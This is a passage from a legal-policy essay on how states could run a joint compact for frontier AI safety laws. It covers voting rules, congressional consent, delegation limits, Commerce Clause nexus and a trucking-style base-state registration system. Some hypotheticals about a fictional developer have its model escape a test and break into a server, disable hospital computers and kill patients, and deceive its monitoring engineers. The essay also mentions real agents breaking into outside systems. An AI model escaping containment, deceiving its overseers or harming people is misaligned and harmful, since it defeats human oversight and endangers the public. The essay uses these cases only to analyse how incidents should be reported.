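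Rulemaking is different because the voting rule matters more when there are only three members. The insurance commission gives each state one vote and needs two-thirds of its members to adopt a standard. Under that rule, New York and Illinois could outvote California, where most of the developers are, in a three-member AI compact. A three-fourths rule like the one in the sales tax agreement would give each state a veto. With four members, both rules require three votes. It would be sensible to let filing begin with two states and delay rulemaking until, say, five or six have joined.

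### How the commission makes rules

Under the Insurance Compact, a management committee of up to 14 members must approve a proposed standard by a two-thirds majority before the full commission votes on it. Six seats go to the states with the most premiums, four to other states with at least 2% of the market, and four to smaller states from different regions. The committee must also consult a group of state legislators, and the commission must notify the insurance committees of each member's legislature. Separate advisory committees represent consumers and the industry.

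The standard takes effect at least 90 days after the commission issues it. A state may opt out before or after it takes effect. Its legislature can do so for any reason by passing a law. Its insurance department can do so by regulation, but must notify the commission within ten business days of the standard's adoption and make detailed findings that the standard would not reasonably protect the state's citizens. If the department needs more time, the commission can suspend the standard in that state until the opt-out process ends.

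An insurer can bypass the commission by filing its product with each state and following each state's law. The commission's standards apply only to products filed with the commission. This option made the compact easier for states to accept, but a similar one would be awkward for frontier AI. An insurer files to get permission to sell a product, which the state can refuse, whereas Larkfield would file an incident report to warn the state. No state would want Larkfield to pick the less demanding of two definitions of an incident after one has occurred. A compact could let developers choose where to file while requiring them to report the same events either way.

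The insurance compact also leaves state attorneys general with their existing powers and preserves ordinary lawsuits over contracts and injuries. An AI compact could likewise move filings to a commission while the New York and Illinois attorneys general kept bringing penalty cases. Under the insurance compact, a state's confidentiality law does not excuse its commissioner from giving the commission relevant records, except privileged ones, and sharing the records does not remove their protection. Similar wording would let the California and Illinois agencies pass confidential reports to an AI commission.

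### Amendment, default and withdrawal

The insurance compact is very hard to amend. The commission may propose an amendment, but it takes effect only after every member's legislature enacts it, and Ballotpedia counts 46 member jurisdictions. Under the same rule, even in a compact with three members, one legislature could block a correction that the other two considered urgent.

Amending the sales tax agreement takes an easier vote. Three-fourths of its governing board can change the text after 30 days' notice to governors and legislative leaders. But an amendment does not change state law by itself, and a state that has to pass a statute normally has until at least the first January two or more years after the amendment. A state that had not passed the statute would not be out of compliance with a March 2028 change until January 2031. Neither procedure would suit a frontier model definition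 that needs regular revision.

If a state does not meet its obligations, the insurance commission notifies it, holds a hearing and suspends its rights under the compact. A state that still does not comply loses its membership. The sales tax board also needs three-fourths of its members, not counting the accused state, to find a state out of compliance or sanction it. Bloomberg Tax's *Nebraska Falls Back in Compliance With Sales Tax Uniformity Pact* (2025) reports that Nebraska passed a law in June 2025 to fix a violation and that the board unanimously accepted the fix in October. The board can remove a state but cannot impose fines. The threat of removal was apparently enough for Nebraska, but it might not be enough for California, which would lose little by leaving a group in which it was the most important member.

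A company has even less power to enforce the sales tax agreement, which bars anyone other than a member state from suing or defending a case on the basis of it. If New York joined a similar AI agreement and then demanded a longer form than the agreed one, Larkfield would have to complete the longer form.

States can usually leave. A member withdraws from the insurance compact by repealing the law by which it joined, and products the commission has already approved stay approved there unless the state formally revokes the approval. The sales tax agreement requires at least 60 days' notice, and withdrawal takes effect on the first day of a quarter, so a state that gave notice on 10 March 2028 would leave on 1 July. The drafters of an AI compact should also settle who keeps the confidential reports when a state leaves, and whether a developer's registration stays valid there until its next renewal.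 The insurance compact ends when only one member is left. That is unlikely with 46 members, but under the same rule a compact of three states would end if two withdrew.

When a compact does not mention withdrawal, a court may have to decide whether a member can leave. New York and New Jersey created a commission in 1953 to fight organised crime at their shared port, when about 70% of waterfront employees worked on the New York side. By 2018, according to New Jersey, more than 80% of both the cargo and the work hours were on its side, and its legislature voted to leave. New York objected, but the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously allowed the withdrawal in *New York v. New Jersey* (2023). The Court applied the ordinary contract rule that either party may end a contract that requires continuing performance for an indefinite time, and added that states do not easily give up their sovereignty.

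That rule does not cover compacts that set boundaries, divide water or transfer property, and states can write a different rule into their compact. The Delaware River Basin Compact, for example, allows a member to end it unilaterally only after 100 years. An AI compact would involve continuing regulation, so a member could leave if the text did not address withdrawal. In the port dispute, shipping moved across New York harbour after the two states had joined their compact. Frontier developers could move their work between states much faster, so a state that joined as the centre of the industry might not remain so.

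### When Congress must consent

The Constitution bars a state from entering into "any Agreement or Compact with another State" without the consent of Congress. In *Virginia v. Tennessee* (1893), the Supreme Court rejected a literal reading of this clause, which would require Congress to approve every arrangement between two state agencies. Justice Stephen Field wrote that consent is necessary only when a combination of states tends to increase their political power in a way that may encroach on the supremacy of the United States. He suggested that two states could agree to drain an unhealthy swamp on their border without involving Congress. The case concerned a boundary the two states had agreed on in 1803, and the Court also held that Congress had implicitly approved that boundary by using it for decades to organise courts, elections and tax collection.

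*U.S. Steel v. Multistate Tax Commission* (1978) applied Field's test to a compact with a working commission, which audited large companies on behalf of member states and proposed uniform tax regulations. Companies facing audits argued that the compact was void because Congress had never approved it. The Court upheld the compact because the members had gained no power over companies that they lacked separately, each was free to reject the commission's regulations, and each could leave at any time.

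In *Northeast Bancorp v. Board of Governors* (1985), the Court considered similar laws in Massachusetts and Connecticut that opened each state's banking market only to bank companies from elsewhere in New England. It doubted that the laws were a compact, because the states had created no joint body, each could repeal its law alone, and neither required the other to copy the regional limit. The Court added that even if the laws were a compact, they did not increase the New England states' political power at the expense of other states or affect the federal structure.

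On these precedents, states can copy each other's AI laws without asking Congress. A one-way rule that accepts another state's incident report very probably does not need Congress's approval either. A rule that applied only if the other state accepted reports in return would look more like a compact, but Congress would have to approve it only if it threatened federal supremacy.

A filing-only compact should also pass if the three states created a commission only to run a shared website, issue a common form and send each state its copy. Each state already collects this information, so the commission would add convenience but no new power. Members could leave, and their own legislatures would still decide who must report and when. The commission would be weaker than the Multistate Tax Commission, which could audit companies.

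A commission that made binding safety rules, such as forbidding the release of a model above a certain level of risk in every member state, is a harder case. Its members would have given up the authority to decide which rules applied, which the members in *U.S. Steel* had kept. Opponents would also argue that a few large states were setting national policy, since a developer is unlikely to build one model for California and another for Texas. That argument has more political force when the federal government is actively opposing state regulation of frontier AI, as CSIS describes.

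Still, each state could impose the same rule by itself, and a developer would feel much the same pressure if California did so alone. This favours the compact under both *U.S. Steel* and *Northeast Bancorp*, whose tests concern political power in the federal system more than commercial influence. The insurance commission has also made binding standards for about twenty years without Congress's express consent. Consent is therefore probably unnecessary even for a rulemaking commission, particularly if members can opt out of its rules, but a challenge to such a commission would be much more serious than a challenge to a shared form.

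Crocker criticizes the test, writing that the Court has "essentially read the Compact Clause out of existence," and cites the legal scholar Michael Greve, who points out that other constitutional rules would already void an agreement that interfered with federal supremacy. If a future Court agreed with these critics and gave the clause more force, a rulemaking commission would be more open to challenge than a common filing system.

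### What consent changes

States sometimes ask Congress for consent they do not strictly need, because it changes the compact's legal status. In *Cuyler v. Adams* (1981), the Supreme Court held that congressional consent turns an interstate agreement into federal law if Congress could legislate on its subject. The case concerned a prisoner in Pennsylvania who was fighting his transfer to New Jersey for trial. Both states belonged to an agreement on such transfers, and Congress had consented in advance in a 1934 law on cooperation against crime.

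Commercial AI development across state lines would almost certainly be such a subject. Federal courts could then settle what the compact meant, so conflicting interpretations of the same definition by judges in California and New York would not last. The compact would also override conflicting state laws, including any that a state passed while it was a member. *New York v. New Jersey* repeats both points and describes an approved compact as both a contract and a federal statute. Congressional consent could also protect the compact against federal preemption.

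The drawback is that Congress gains influence over the text. It can attach conditions to its approval, and in the port compact it kept the power to "alter, amend, or repeal" the whole agreement. States that want a compact because Congress has not legislated would be asking the same Congress to approve it.

### How much power a commission can receive

A compact that Congress has not approved remains state law, and each member's constitution limits which powers its legislature can give away. The leading case involves the insurance compact. In January 2014, Amica Life Insurance sold a $500,000 life insurance policy in Colorado. The policy followed a standard set by the insurance commission and excluded suicide for the first two years. The policyholder killed himself after about fourteen months. A Colorado statute allowed insurers to use suicide as a defence only in the first year, so the beneficiary,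 Michael Wertz, argued that Amica had to pay.

In *Amica Life Insurance Company v. Wertz* (2020), the Colorado Supreme Court agreed with Wertz that the legislature could not constitutionally give an interstate commission the power to override a state statute. Only the legislature can make law in Colorado. It can let an agency fill in details but not override a statute, and the court saw no reason to give an interstate commission more power than a Colorado agency. In earlier cases, compact rules had prevailed over state statutes because Congress had approved those compacts. The court limited its decision to compacts without congressional approval and to rules that conflict with Colorado statutes.

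The main reply is that Colorado's legislature never gave its power away. It chose to join a system in which the commission would set standards, and it seems to have kept final authority because it could reject any standard at any time by passing a law. The state also had a vote on the commission, and legislative committees received notice before the commission adopted each standard. In the Insurance Compact's *Supplemental Brief of Amicus Curiae*, the commission stressed that its authority came from an agreement the legislature itself had enacted.

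The court was not persuaded, because it knew of no authority that excused an improper delegation merely because the legislature could reject the result afterwards. An opt-out from a standard already in force applies only to the future, so the standard would govern every policy sold in the meantime. The court also noted, without deciding the issue, that a standard can take effect while the legislature is not in session. For example, a standard adopted in June could apply from September, when many state legislatures have adjourned.

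The right to opt out of rules answers the federal question better than the one under Colorado's constitution. The test in *U.S. Steel* was whether the members kept their independence, and the freedom to reject rules is good evidence that they did. Colorado's constitution requires the legislature to make the law, and a legislature that stays silent after a notice has not voted on the rule. Requiring each legislature to approve a rule before it took effect would fully answer this objection, but the states would then be back to passing separate laws, with the delays that a commission was meant to avoid.

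In response, the commission's governance committee prepared a statement finding that the compact has implied congressional consent, as the Insurance Compact explained to its members. The Insurance Compact also warned in a set of questions and answers that other states have similar limits on delegation. *Virginia v. Tennessee* allows for implied consent, but a commission's statement about its own powers does not bind a court. A new AI compact could not use this argument, because Congress would have done nothing that implied approval.

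The commission has continued to set standards since the Colorado decision. It adopted new and amended standards for group insurance in 2025, according to the Insurance Compact's *2025 Annual Report*. A clause in the compact limits the effect of such rulings. If a provision exceeds the constitutional powers of one state's legislature, it has no effect in that state, and the state's own agency keeps the power that the provision would have given the commission. The other members are unaffected.

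Courts in California, New York and Illinois don't have to follow Colorado's, but an AI compact would be safer if it didn't depend on them disagreeing with Colorado's. A commission could choose the form, the website and the file format without contradicting any statute. The legislatures could enact the reporting deadline directly by putting it in the compact itself.

The computing threshold is harder, because all three statutes fix it, but it needs to change. In an earlier Colorado case, the court upheld a statute that let the highway department replace a standard speed limit if a traffic study showed the new limit to be reasonable and safe. A frontier AI statute could similarly set 10^26 operations as the starting figure and let the commission replace it after finding, on stated evidence, that a different figure better identified models capable of catastrophic harm. The commission would then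 be applying the statute when it changed the number.

Companies also need some protection. Suppose a commission rule gave developers five days to report an incident, New York's statute still required a report within 72 hours, and Larkfield filed on the fourth day. A New York court that took Colorado's view would treat the report as late, and Larkfield could face a penalty of up to $1 million for following the commission's rule. Each legislature could prevent this by stating in the law that adopts the compact that good-faith compliance with a commission rule is a defence until a court sets the rule aside.

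## Which states have a claim on a system with no single location

Even after joining a compact, a state needs nexus, the connection to a company that allows the state to regulate or charge that company. A factory's connection to a state is clear from its address, but a frontier model may have some link to every state.

Suppose Larkfield trained its newest model in two data centres, using 2 × 10^26 operations in Ohio and 1 × 10^26 in Iowa. Its executives and engineers manage the model from Texas. A cloud provider runs it on servers in Virginia, Oregon and Arizona and sends each request to whichever site has spare capacity. People use it in all fifty states. Larkfield has no offices, staff or servers in California, New York or Illinois.

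Discussions of such a model often treat three questions as one: which states may regulate Larkfield, which of them should register it, and how they should divide its activity when they charge fees. The answers can differ, as they do for a truck that crosses ten states. The truck must obey the traffic laws of all ten, but it carries one state's license plate, and its owner pays each state according to the miles driven there. The question of which states may regulate comes first, because a state without authority over Larkfield can neither register it nor charge it fees.

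### The territorial wording of the three laws

Only New York's law has a general territorial clause. The New York State Senate text covers a frontier model only if it is "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" within the state. Because the clause applies to models rather than companies, New York must determine coverage separately for each model. Larkfield's newest model is covered because New Yorkers use it, and the act counts making a model available to others for use as deployment.

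California's SB 53 has no such clause. In AGORA's archived copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the duties apply to any "person" who has trained or started to train a frontier model. Read literally, that includes an Ohio company that has never had a customer in California. A court would probably read it more narrowly, because California's courts presume that the legislature does not mean to regulate conduct outside the state unless a law's language or purpose shows otherwise.

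The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* combines these approaches. Its registration section uses New York's "in whole or in part" formula, while its duties to publish, undergo audits and report incidents have no territorial limit. Illinois courts apply a presumption similar to California's.

According to a law firm's commentary on Mondaq, all three laws cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in the state. That interpretation is narrower than the text of the California and Illinois laws, but it is a sensible guess at how those states' courts would rule. New York's law can also cover a company that has no users in the state but develops or operates a model there.

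None of the three laws limits reporting to incidents that happen in the state. A developer must report any critical safety incident "pertaining to" its frontier models, so if Larkfield's newest model injured people only in Ohio, Larkfield would still have to tell California, New York and Illinois.

### Cases that test the wording

New York's clause can miss models that a developer uses only internally. Suppose Larkfield has a more capable successor that only its Texas staff use, on the machines in Ohio. Larkfield has not deployed the successor, and nobody develops or operates it in New York, so Larkfield can leave it out of the quarterly summaries it sends there. If one engineer moves to Brooklyn and works on the successor from home, development arguably takes place "in part" in New York and the duty to report it begins. This result is odd because the summaries exist in large part to cover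 unreleased models. The California and Illinois wording covers the successor wherever the engineer lives, although those states have a weaker claim to regulate a model that nobody there uses.

Outside testing raises a similar question. If a laboratory in New York evaluates the successor, Larkfield has not deployed it, because the act does not count access given mainly for evaluation as deployment. But the model may be "operating" in New York, and the act does not define that word. The state's regulator, DIGIT, could settle the question with a regulation.

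Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, raise the opposite problem. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, an essay for the venture capital firm a16z, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argued that a developer with no New York business could come under the RAISE Act because another company built a New York service on its model. A licence banning use in New York would not help much, since users could easily get round it. The essay predates the 2026 amendment, but the legislature kept the territorial wording, so the argument still holds.

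Their further claim, that every open-source developer would have to comply, does not fit the present law. Few open-weight models need more than 10^26 operations, and only companies with over $500 million in revenue have to register. A start-up that adapts someone else's large model also falls outside the New York and California definitions, which cover a person who has used, or intends to use, that much computing. The definition in the Illinois General Assembly text is less explicit. The original developer therefore keeps the reporting duty even when strangers run the model. It may first hear of an accident from the news, and its 72-hour reporting period in Illinois would probably start only then.

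Foreign developers are not exempt. A Paris company that sells subscriptions to New Yorkers deploys its model in New York, and the revenue test counts its worldwide sales. Collecting a fine from it would be harder, because foreign courts generally refuse to enforce another government's penalties. A state might instead try to fine an American cloud provider that runs the company's model, since the penalty in both New York and Illinois for operating without a disclosure statement applies to "any person". But only large frontier developers have to file, so a court would probably limit the penalty to them.

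It is unclear where a model operates when it acts as an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by operating software. Suppose the successor escapes from a test in Ohio and breaks into a company's server in Albany, much as agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside systems in the summer of 2026. The model's computation still happens in Ohio, but the commands it sends run in Albany. If this counts as operating "in part" in New York, the act starts to apply to the successor when it breaks in. New York might then receive an incident report about a model for which it had never received a risk summary.

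### Possible connecting factors

Legislators could choose other connections. The table sets out six.

| Factor | How a state would measure it | How easily it moves | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | The address where senior managers work | The registered address moves quickly, the managers less so | States where people use the model or suffer harm from it |
| Training site | The share of computing operations in each data centre | The next training run can go elsewhere | Everything that happens after training, and models trained abroad |
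| Hosting site | The cloud provider's records of where it ran each request | Within minutes, often automatically | Copies on private machines |
| Users | Account details, billing addresses and network locations | The developer can block a state but cannot move its people | Internal-only models, many open-weight models, and people who reach a model through another company's product |
| Revenue | Sales by customer location | Contracts can run through a customer's head office in another state | Free services, open weights and internal use |
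| Place of harm | Where the injuries or damage occurred | The developer cannot move it afterwards | Near misses, and all the duties that come before an accident |

Larkfield has its headquarters in Texas, trained its newest model in Ohio and Iowa, and hosts it in Virginia, Oregon and Arizona. None of these six states has a law like those of California, New York and Illinois. If a state's authority depended on where a developer has its headquarters or where it trains or hosts its models, a developer could avoid state regulation by choosing those locations, and the states with the most users would have no authority.

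The training site is also a weak legal test because a developer could split a run across states. If each state counted only the operations within its borders, Larkfield could run 10^26 operations in each of three states without meeting any state's definition of a frontier model, which requires more than 10^26. The existing laws prevent this by counting the whole run. The hosting site is an even weaker test, since the cloud provider may move the work from Oregon to Arizona overnight without Larkfield noticing.

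The location of a developer's users is the best single factor for deciding which states may regulate it. A state has the clearest duty to protect the users who live there, and a developer can't drop those users without losing their business. Network addresses are an imperfect guide to location, because people travel or hide where they are, but a state only needs to know that Larkfield has a substantial number of users there. Setting fees requires much more precise measurement, because a small error changes how much each state collects.

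A different connection must tie a state to models used only inside the company. The obvious one is the developer's headquarters, supplemented by the places where staff develop or use the model. Place of harm works best for emergencies, because the state that has to respond needs the information whether or not it has a frontier AI law.

### Regulating a seller from outside the state

Larkfield's lack of offices in the three states would have mattered more before 2018, at least for tax. Until then, a state could make a seller collect sales tax only if the seller had a physical presence there, such as a shop or a warehouse. South Dakota passed a law covering any seller that delivered more than $100,000 of goods or services into the state in a year, or made at least 200 separate sales there. In *South Dakota v. Wayfair* (2018), the Supreme Court abandoned the physical-presence rule by five votes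 to four. It held that large online retailers with that much business in the state had a substantial connection to it.

*Wayfair* concerned a tax, so it does not decide how far a state's safety law can reach, but its reasoning suits AI companies well. A developer with a million subscribers in New York has a more meaningful connection to the state than one that rents a single desk there.

The South Dakota law also required a minimum level of business in the state, which the AI laws do not. Their $500 million test is based on total revenue, so a developer with one customer in Illinois can have the same duties as a developer with ten million. Adding an in-state minimum would make the laws easier to defend and would exempt few developers, because a company of this size seldom has only a handful of users in Illinois.

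The Court also noted that South Dakota belonged to the Streamlined Sales and Use Tax Agreement, which gave sellers common definitions and free software. It saw this as one sign that the tax would not unduly burden interstate commerce. States with a shared AI form could make a similar argument more easily than three states that demand almost the same report through separate channels.

A connection to Larkfield is still not enough. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts infer from this a limit on state laws, known as the dormant Commerce Clause, that applies even when Congress has not acted. Arnold & Porter's *State AI Regulation Under the DCC* (2025), a memo published by an industry group, divides the limit into three principles: states may not discriminate against outside businesses, regulate conduct beyond their borders or burden interstate commerce excessively.

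*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) is now the main case on how these principles apply to a state law with national effects. California forbids the sale of pork from pigs confined in ways that it considers cruel, even if the farm is in Iowa. Farming groups argued that a state may almost never pass a law that in practice controls business elsewhere. All nine justices rejected a rule that broad.

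The justices disagreed about how much California's law burdened interstate commerce. Under a test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a law that treats in-state and out-of-state businesses alike is still invalid if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. Perault and Ramaswamy write that a majority found the burden insufficient, but only four justices joined that part of the opinion. Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed with the four dissenters that the farmers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden. She voted against the farmers because she did not think a court could weigh their costs against Californians' moral concerns.

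The pork case therefore protects state AI laws less than its result suggests. A developer with good evidence of high costs might persuade five justices that the burden was substantial, and judges may find it easier to weigh costs against public safety than against the treatment of pigs. But the costs look modest so far. The dissenters pointed to a 9.2% cost increase, or $290 million to $348 million. New York's $10.4 million budget for implementing its law is less than 4% of the lower figure. That budget excludes developers' own compliance costs, for which they do not seem to have published a total.

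New York's exemption for academic research poses a small discrimination problem because it covers only accredited colleges and universities "in New York State". A university in Texas that did the same research would not get it. The practical effect is slight, because most universities cannot afford training at this scale, and the act's severability clause would keep the rest in force if the exemption were struck down. Deleting "in New York State" would still be sensible.

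### Whether the laws govern conduct elsewhere

In written testimony to a House subcommittee, *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier*, Frazier (2025) argued that state rules on training frontier models affect other states in a way that rules on pork do not. A farmer can raise some pigs for California and others for everyone else, and "a pig is a pig" either way. A developer cannot afford fifty separate training runs, so a state that changes how a model is trained changes the model that the whole country receives. People in other states would bear the consequences without having elected the legislators responsible. Frazier points out that Virginia had about 20% of the population at the founding but no more authority over national matters than Delaware. California, New York and Illinois together have a similar share of the population today.

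This objection would be serious if any of the three state laws told developers how to train their models, but none does. They require a company to describe its own methods, follow what it has published and report certain facts, and Larkfield can do all of that with one model and one framework. On the day the Illinois House passed its bill, OpenAI released a Frontier Governance Framework designed to align with all three laws, according to Mondaq. Frazier himself accepts that states may require disclosures "in particular contexts", although he thinks regulating frontier models belongs exclusively to the national government.

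The laws affect decisions outside the three states. If Larkfield's framework promises extra testing before a risky model goes into internal use, Illinois can fine the company for skipping the tests in Ohio. From 2028, its auditor will also examine internal controls in Texas. Perault and Ramaswamy object that a company in Seattle or Austin would have to publish information about practices that people elsewhere decide on and carry out. That is true, but many ordinary disclosure rules have the same reach. For example, a state can require food labels to list ingredients added at a factory in another state.

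*Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, makes the opposing case. It argues that state AI laws generally apply evenly to companies that serve a state's residents, wherever those companies are headquartered, and that technology has weakened the old objection to state regulation of the internet. In *American Libraries Association v. Pataki*, a federal court struck down a New York law on online content because publishers could not tell where their readers were. Companies can now adjust a service by location. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court took account of such changes when it upheld a Texas age-verification law, though it ruled on free-speech grounds.

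The point about equal treatment is sound, apart from New York's university exemption. The point about technology helps the states less here than it would with a law on chatbots or online content. Larkfield could leave the New York market by blocking users there, but it could not confine New York's requirements to New York, because a framework describes how the whole company manages risk. A developer that has already released its weights cannot even leave the market. The essay's claim that state AI laws do not try to regulate conduct wholly outside the state fits New York's territorial clause better than California's unlimited wording.

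Lower courts have not settled how much of the rule against regulating conduct in other states survives. A federal appeals court struck down a Minnesota drug-pricing law in 2025 because it controlled the price of sales in other states. The Civitas Institute, which wants courts to enforce the rule more strictly, acknowledges that a few appeals courts apply it only to laws on prices. The AI laws set no prices, so they would probably pass even where courts still use the rule. Judges may have to decide the question, because the executive order of December 2025 contemplates federal lawsuits on dormant Commerce Clause grounds, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation.

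The due process clause also limits a state's power over companies that did not seek its business. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), an English manufacturer sold metal-cutting machines through an American distributor, and one of the machines injured a man in New Jersey. The Supreme Court held that he could not sue the manufacturer there because it had not aimed its business at the state. A developer that posts weights on a public website and does nothing else to attract New Yorkers could make much the same argument. Larkfield serves New Yorkers directly, so that argument would not be open to it.

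Under current law, all fifty states could probably require Larkfield to make disclosures and report incidents, because people use its model in every state. A state's claim is weaker for an open-weight model that somebody else brings into the state, and weakest for an internal model at a company that does no business there.

### A rule attached to the developer

A compact could avoid most of this searching by attaching its duties to the developer instead of to each model. It would cover a large frontier developer once the company offered any frontier model to users in a member state, or developed or used one there. The duties would then apply to all of the company's frontier models, wherever they ran. Larkfield would be covered because it has users in Illinois, and its duties would extend to the unreleased successor in Ohio. Those duties would stay the same if the cloud provider moved its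 servers from Oregon to Nevada.

Following *Wayfair*, the drafters could set a minimum, such as $1 million a year in revenue from the member states. They would need a second test based on user numbers for free services, and perhaps one based on downloads for open weights. The exact figures matter less than letting a company work out in advance whether the compact applies to it.

Developers would object that this rule lets California ask about a model that has never left Ohio. The best answer is that the company's overall controls affect its customers everywhere. State insurance regulators examine the finances of insurers from other states because losses elsewhere could leave local policyholders unpaid. Likewise, a developer that loses control of an unreleased model can endanger people who use only its released ones.

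The rule would still miss some companies. For example, an investment firm in Texas might train a frontier model for its own trading and have enough revenue to count as large, but have no users or staff in any member state. A compact cannot create the missing connection. Congress could help in part by authorising state laws that the dormant Commerce Clause would otherwise forbid, but it cannot waive due process.

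Incidents are more closely tied to particular places. For example, a user in Ohio could give Larkfield's newest model a task, and the model, running in Virginia, could disable hospital computers in Chicago and Newark, killing several patients. Under a compact, California, New York and Illinois could require Larkfield to file a single report. They would also have to decide whether Illinois leads the inquiry because people died there, and how many penalties a late report could bring. If each member treated the same delay as a first violation of its own law, the maximum fines would total $3 million instead of $1 million.

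As a non-member, New Jersey, where other patients died, would have no right to the report. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger might help. All three laws let the developer notify whichever authority suits the incident, and their wording does not require that authority to be in the state that passed the law. A compact could keep this rule and add a duty to send the full report to any state where people were hurt.

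Other incidents have no place of harm. If the successor in Ohio deceived the engineers monitoring it in Texas, and they caught the deception before anyone was hurt, Larkfield might still have to report the incident. New York's clause would probably exclude it, but the California and Illinois laws, read literally, would cover it. Under a rule attached to the developer, Larkfield would have to report it to the compact's members without having to decide where the deception took place.

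## One state registering and auditing for the others

If a compact's duties attach to Larkfield as a company, the members can also agree that one of them, the base state, will register and audit Larkfield for all of them. American trucking has worked this way for decades, and European data protection regulators use a similar method. A truck's base state mostly counts things such as vehicles, miles and gallons of fuel. A base state for frontier AI would also have to judge how well a company manages danger, so the European experience is the better guide to what could go wrong.

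### Three trucking agreements

A haulage company in St. Louis whose trucks also run through Illinois and Ohio would have Missouri as its base state under three agreements. The International Registration Plan (IRP) covers its licence plates, and the International Fuel Tax Agreement (IFTA) covers its fuel tax. The Unified Carrier Registration Agreement (UCR) covers an annual registration that Congress created in 2005 for interstate carriers and related businesses.

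| | IRP | IFTA | UCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the company gets its base | It needs an established place of business there, some travel there, and records that it keeps or can produce there | Normally the member where it registers its trucks, with some travel there and records that it can produce there | The state of its principal place of business |
| What it files | A list of vehicles and the distance they travelled in each jurisdiction | A quarterly return of distance and fuel for each member | A yearly form giving its identity and fleet size |
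| What other members receive | Their fees, with data on the company and its vehicles | Their tax, with a breakdown | Its registration status, through a shared database, and any money due |
| Who audits | The base | The base | The base, mainly by checking fleet size |
| Who reviews the base | Other members | Other members | A national board |
| Companies based outside the membership | Residence in a member state, or temporary permits | Temporary permits, if no member can serve as base | A participating state where the company has an office, or else a nearby one |

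The IRP's 59 members are the 48 contiguous states, the District of Columbia and ten Canadian provinces, according to OOIDA, an association of independent truck drivers.

Under the plan, the company in St. Louis pays Missouri for every jurisdiction at once and gets a plate and a "cab card" for each truck. MoDOT, Missouri's transport department, explains that each base sends the other members their fees through a clearinghouse, along with information about the registrants and their vehicles. Ohio gets its money and a record of each truck without dealing with the company.

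The New Hampshire General Court's *NH SB98* (2011), which wrote the plan's terms into state law, provides that a company's payment to its base jurisdiction settles what it owes the other members. If Missouri then paid Ohio late, Ohio would presumably have to pursue Missouri rather than the company. An AI compact would need the same rule for documents, so that a statement filed with Larkfield's base state immediately counts as filed in every member state. Otherwise Larkfield's lawyers would keep sending copies to every agency in case the base state lost one.

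The plan also lets some companies join by choice. According to Ohio BMV's *IRP Plan Article II Definitions*, the owners of certain vehicles outside the plan's main definition may register them under it if the vehicles travel in two or more member jurisdictions. An AI compact could similarly let a smaller frontier developer register voluntarily, perhaps because it expects to pass $500 million in revenue soon.

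Members have safeguards in case another member audits too little or makes errors. IFTA, Inc.'s *Audit Manual* (2026) requires each base jurisdiction to audit an average of 3% of its accounts a year, excluding new licensees. An audit must cover a full licence year or at least four consecutive quarters. An audit of several years of one company's returns counts only once, so a state cannot split it into several to meet its quota. The IRP sets the same 3% average. Under IFTA, a member that finds errors in the base jurisdiction's working papers can give notice and re-examine the audit.

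The quota exists because a base state pays for audits that mostly recover other states' money. A base state for frontier AI would also have a weak incentive to audit, but a quota wouldn't fix that. If ten large developers registered, auditing 3% of them a year would mean roughly one audit every three years across the industry, while Illinois will require one a year for each company. The number of audits is also a poor measure of their quality. Reviewers from other states would learn more by reading a few of Larkfield's quarterly risk summaries and checking whether the base state's staff had noticed the same problems.

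IFTA is an encouraging precedent for officials in one state administering another state's law, since Missouri's auditors apply Ohio's tax rate when they calculate what the company owes Ohio. But New York's requirement that a developer describe its safeguards "in detail" is more open to interpretation than a tax rate.

### Addresses for hire

The weak point of any base-state system is the choice of base. The IRP defines an established place of business strictly to try to stop companies from shopping for a base state. In MoDOT's version, it must be a physical building that the company owns or leases, open during regular hours. At least one permanent employee must work there on the general management of the trucking business, not just on credentials and distance and fuel reporting. An independent contractor does not count as staff.

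Companies tried to get around this test. According to Heavy Duty Trucking, a trade magazine, licensing agents in low-fee states marketed their own addresses to carriers as an IRP base. A dispute committee of the plan's governing body ruled against the practice, and an Oklahoma City agent, Truckers Bookkeeping Service, went to court, arguing that the committee had no authority to rule on it. The Oklahoma Tax Commission also sued the governing body, seeking a declaration of its rights, in *Oklahoma ex rel. Oklahoma Tax Com'n v. Intern. Regis. Plan, Inc* (U.S. District Court, W.D. Oklahoma, 2003).

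Oklahoma also tightened its own test and began telling carriers across the country that they did not meet it. A source quoted in Heavy Duty Trucking's *Oklahoma Giving Many Carriers the Boot* said the state was rejecting almost 60% of the companies seeking to register there. That is a single second-hand estimate, but it suggests a large share of Oklahoma's registrants had little real presence in the state.

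A carrier should gain little from moving its base, because the main fee depends on how far its trucks travel in each state, wherever it registers them. The attraction must therefore have been mostly other taxes and easier service. A frontier developer would have more to gain, since a lenient base state could spare it awkward questions about its most capable models.

Oklahoma lets a company with no established place of business register as a resident instead. To do so, the company must sign the Oklahoma Corporation Commission's *Statement of No Established Place of Business*, which declares under penalty of perjury that it has no such place in any IRP jurisdiction. This safeguard keeps a company that has an established place of business elsewhere from using the fallback to register in Oklahoma.

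### Choosing a base for a frontier developer

Headquarters would be the easiest test to apply, because the disclosure statements in New York and Illinois already include the principal place of business. The test works well for a company with all its staff in one city, but less well if the executives are in Manhattan and the people who test the models and guard the weights are in San Francisco. New York's examiners would then spend much of their time travelling or on video calls.

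A compact could set a better test by adapting the truckers' definition. A company's base would be the office where permanent employees with authority over its frontier AI framework work, and where it can produce its risk assessments, incident logs and test results on request. A law firm or compliance agent in Chicago would not qualify, just as the licensing agents did not. The location of the records should not be enough by itself, since a company can quickly copy its files to a server in any state.

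Safety teams are often spread over several cities. In those cases, the compact could designate the state where the senior person who approves the company's risk assessments usually works. Illinois's audit would provide a check on this information. From 2028, an outside auditor must assess how the company designates and empowers the senior personnel responsible for implementing its controls, and will therefore have to find out who they are.

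Letting developers choose their base freely would be tolerable only if the base did purely clerical work. Oklahoma's experience is strong evidence that companies will use a loose rule for advantages unrelated to good supervision. Free choice would, however, avoid disputes over definitions, and a company might choose the agency with the best technical staff because it wanted quick and competent answers. Agencies might also improve to attract registrants, particularly if registrants paid fees.

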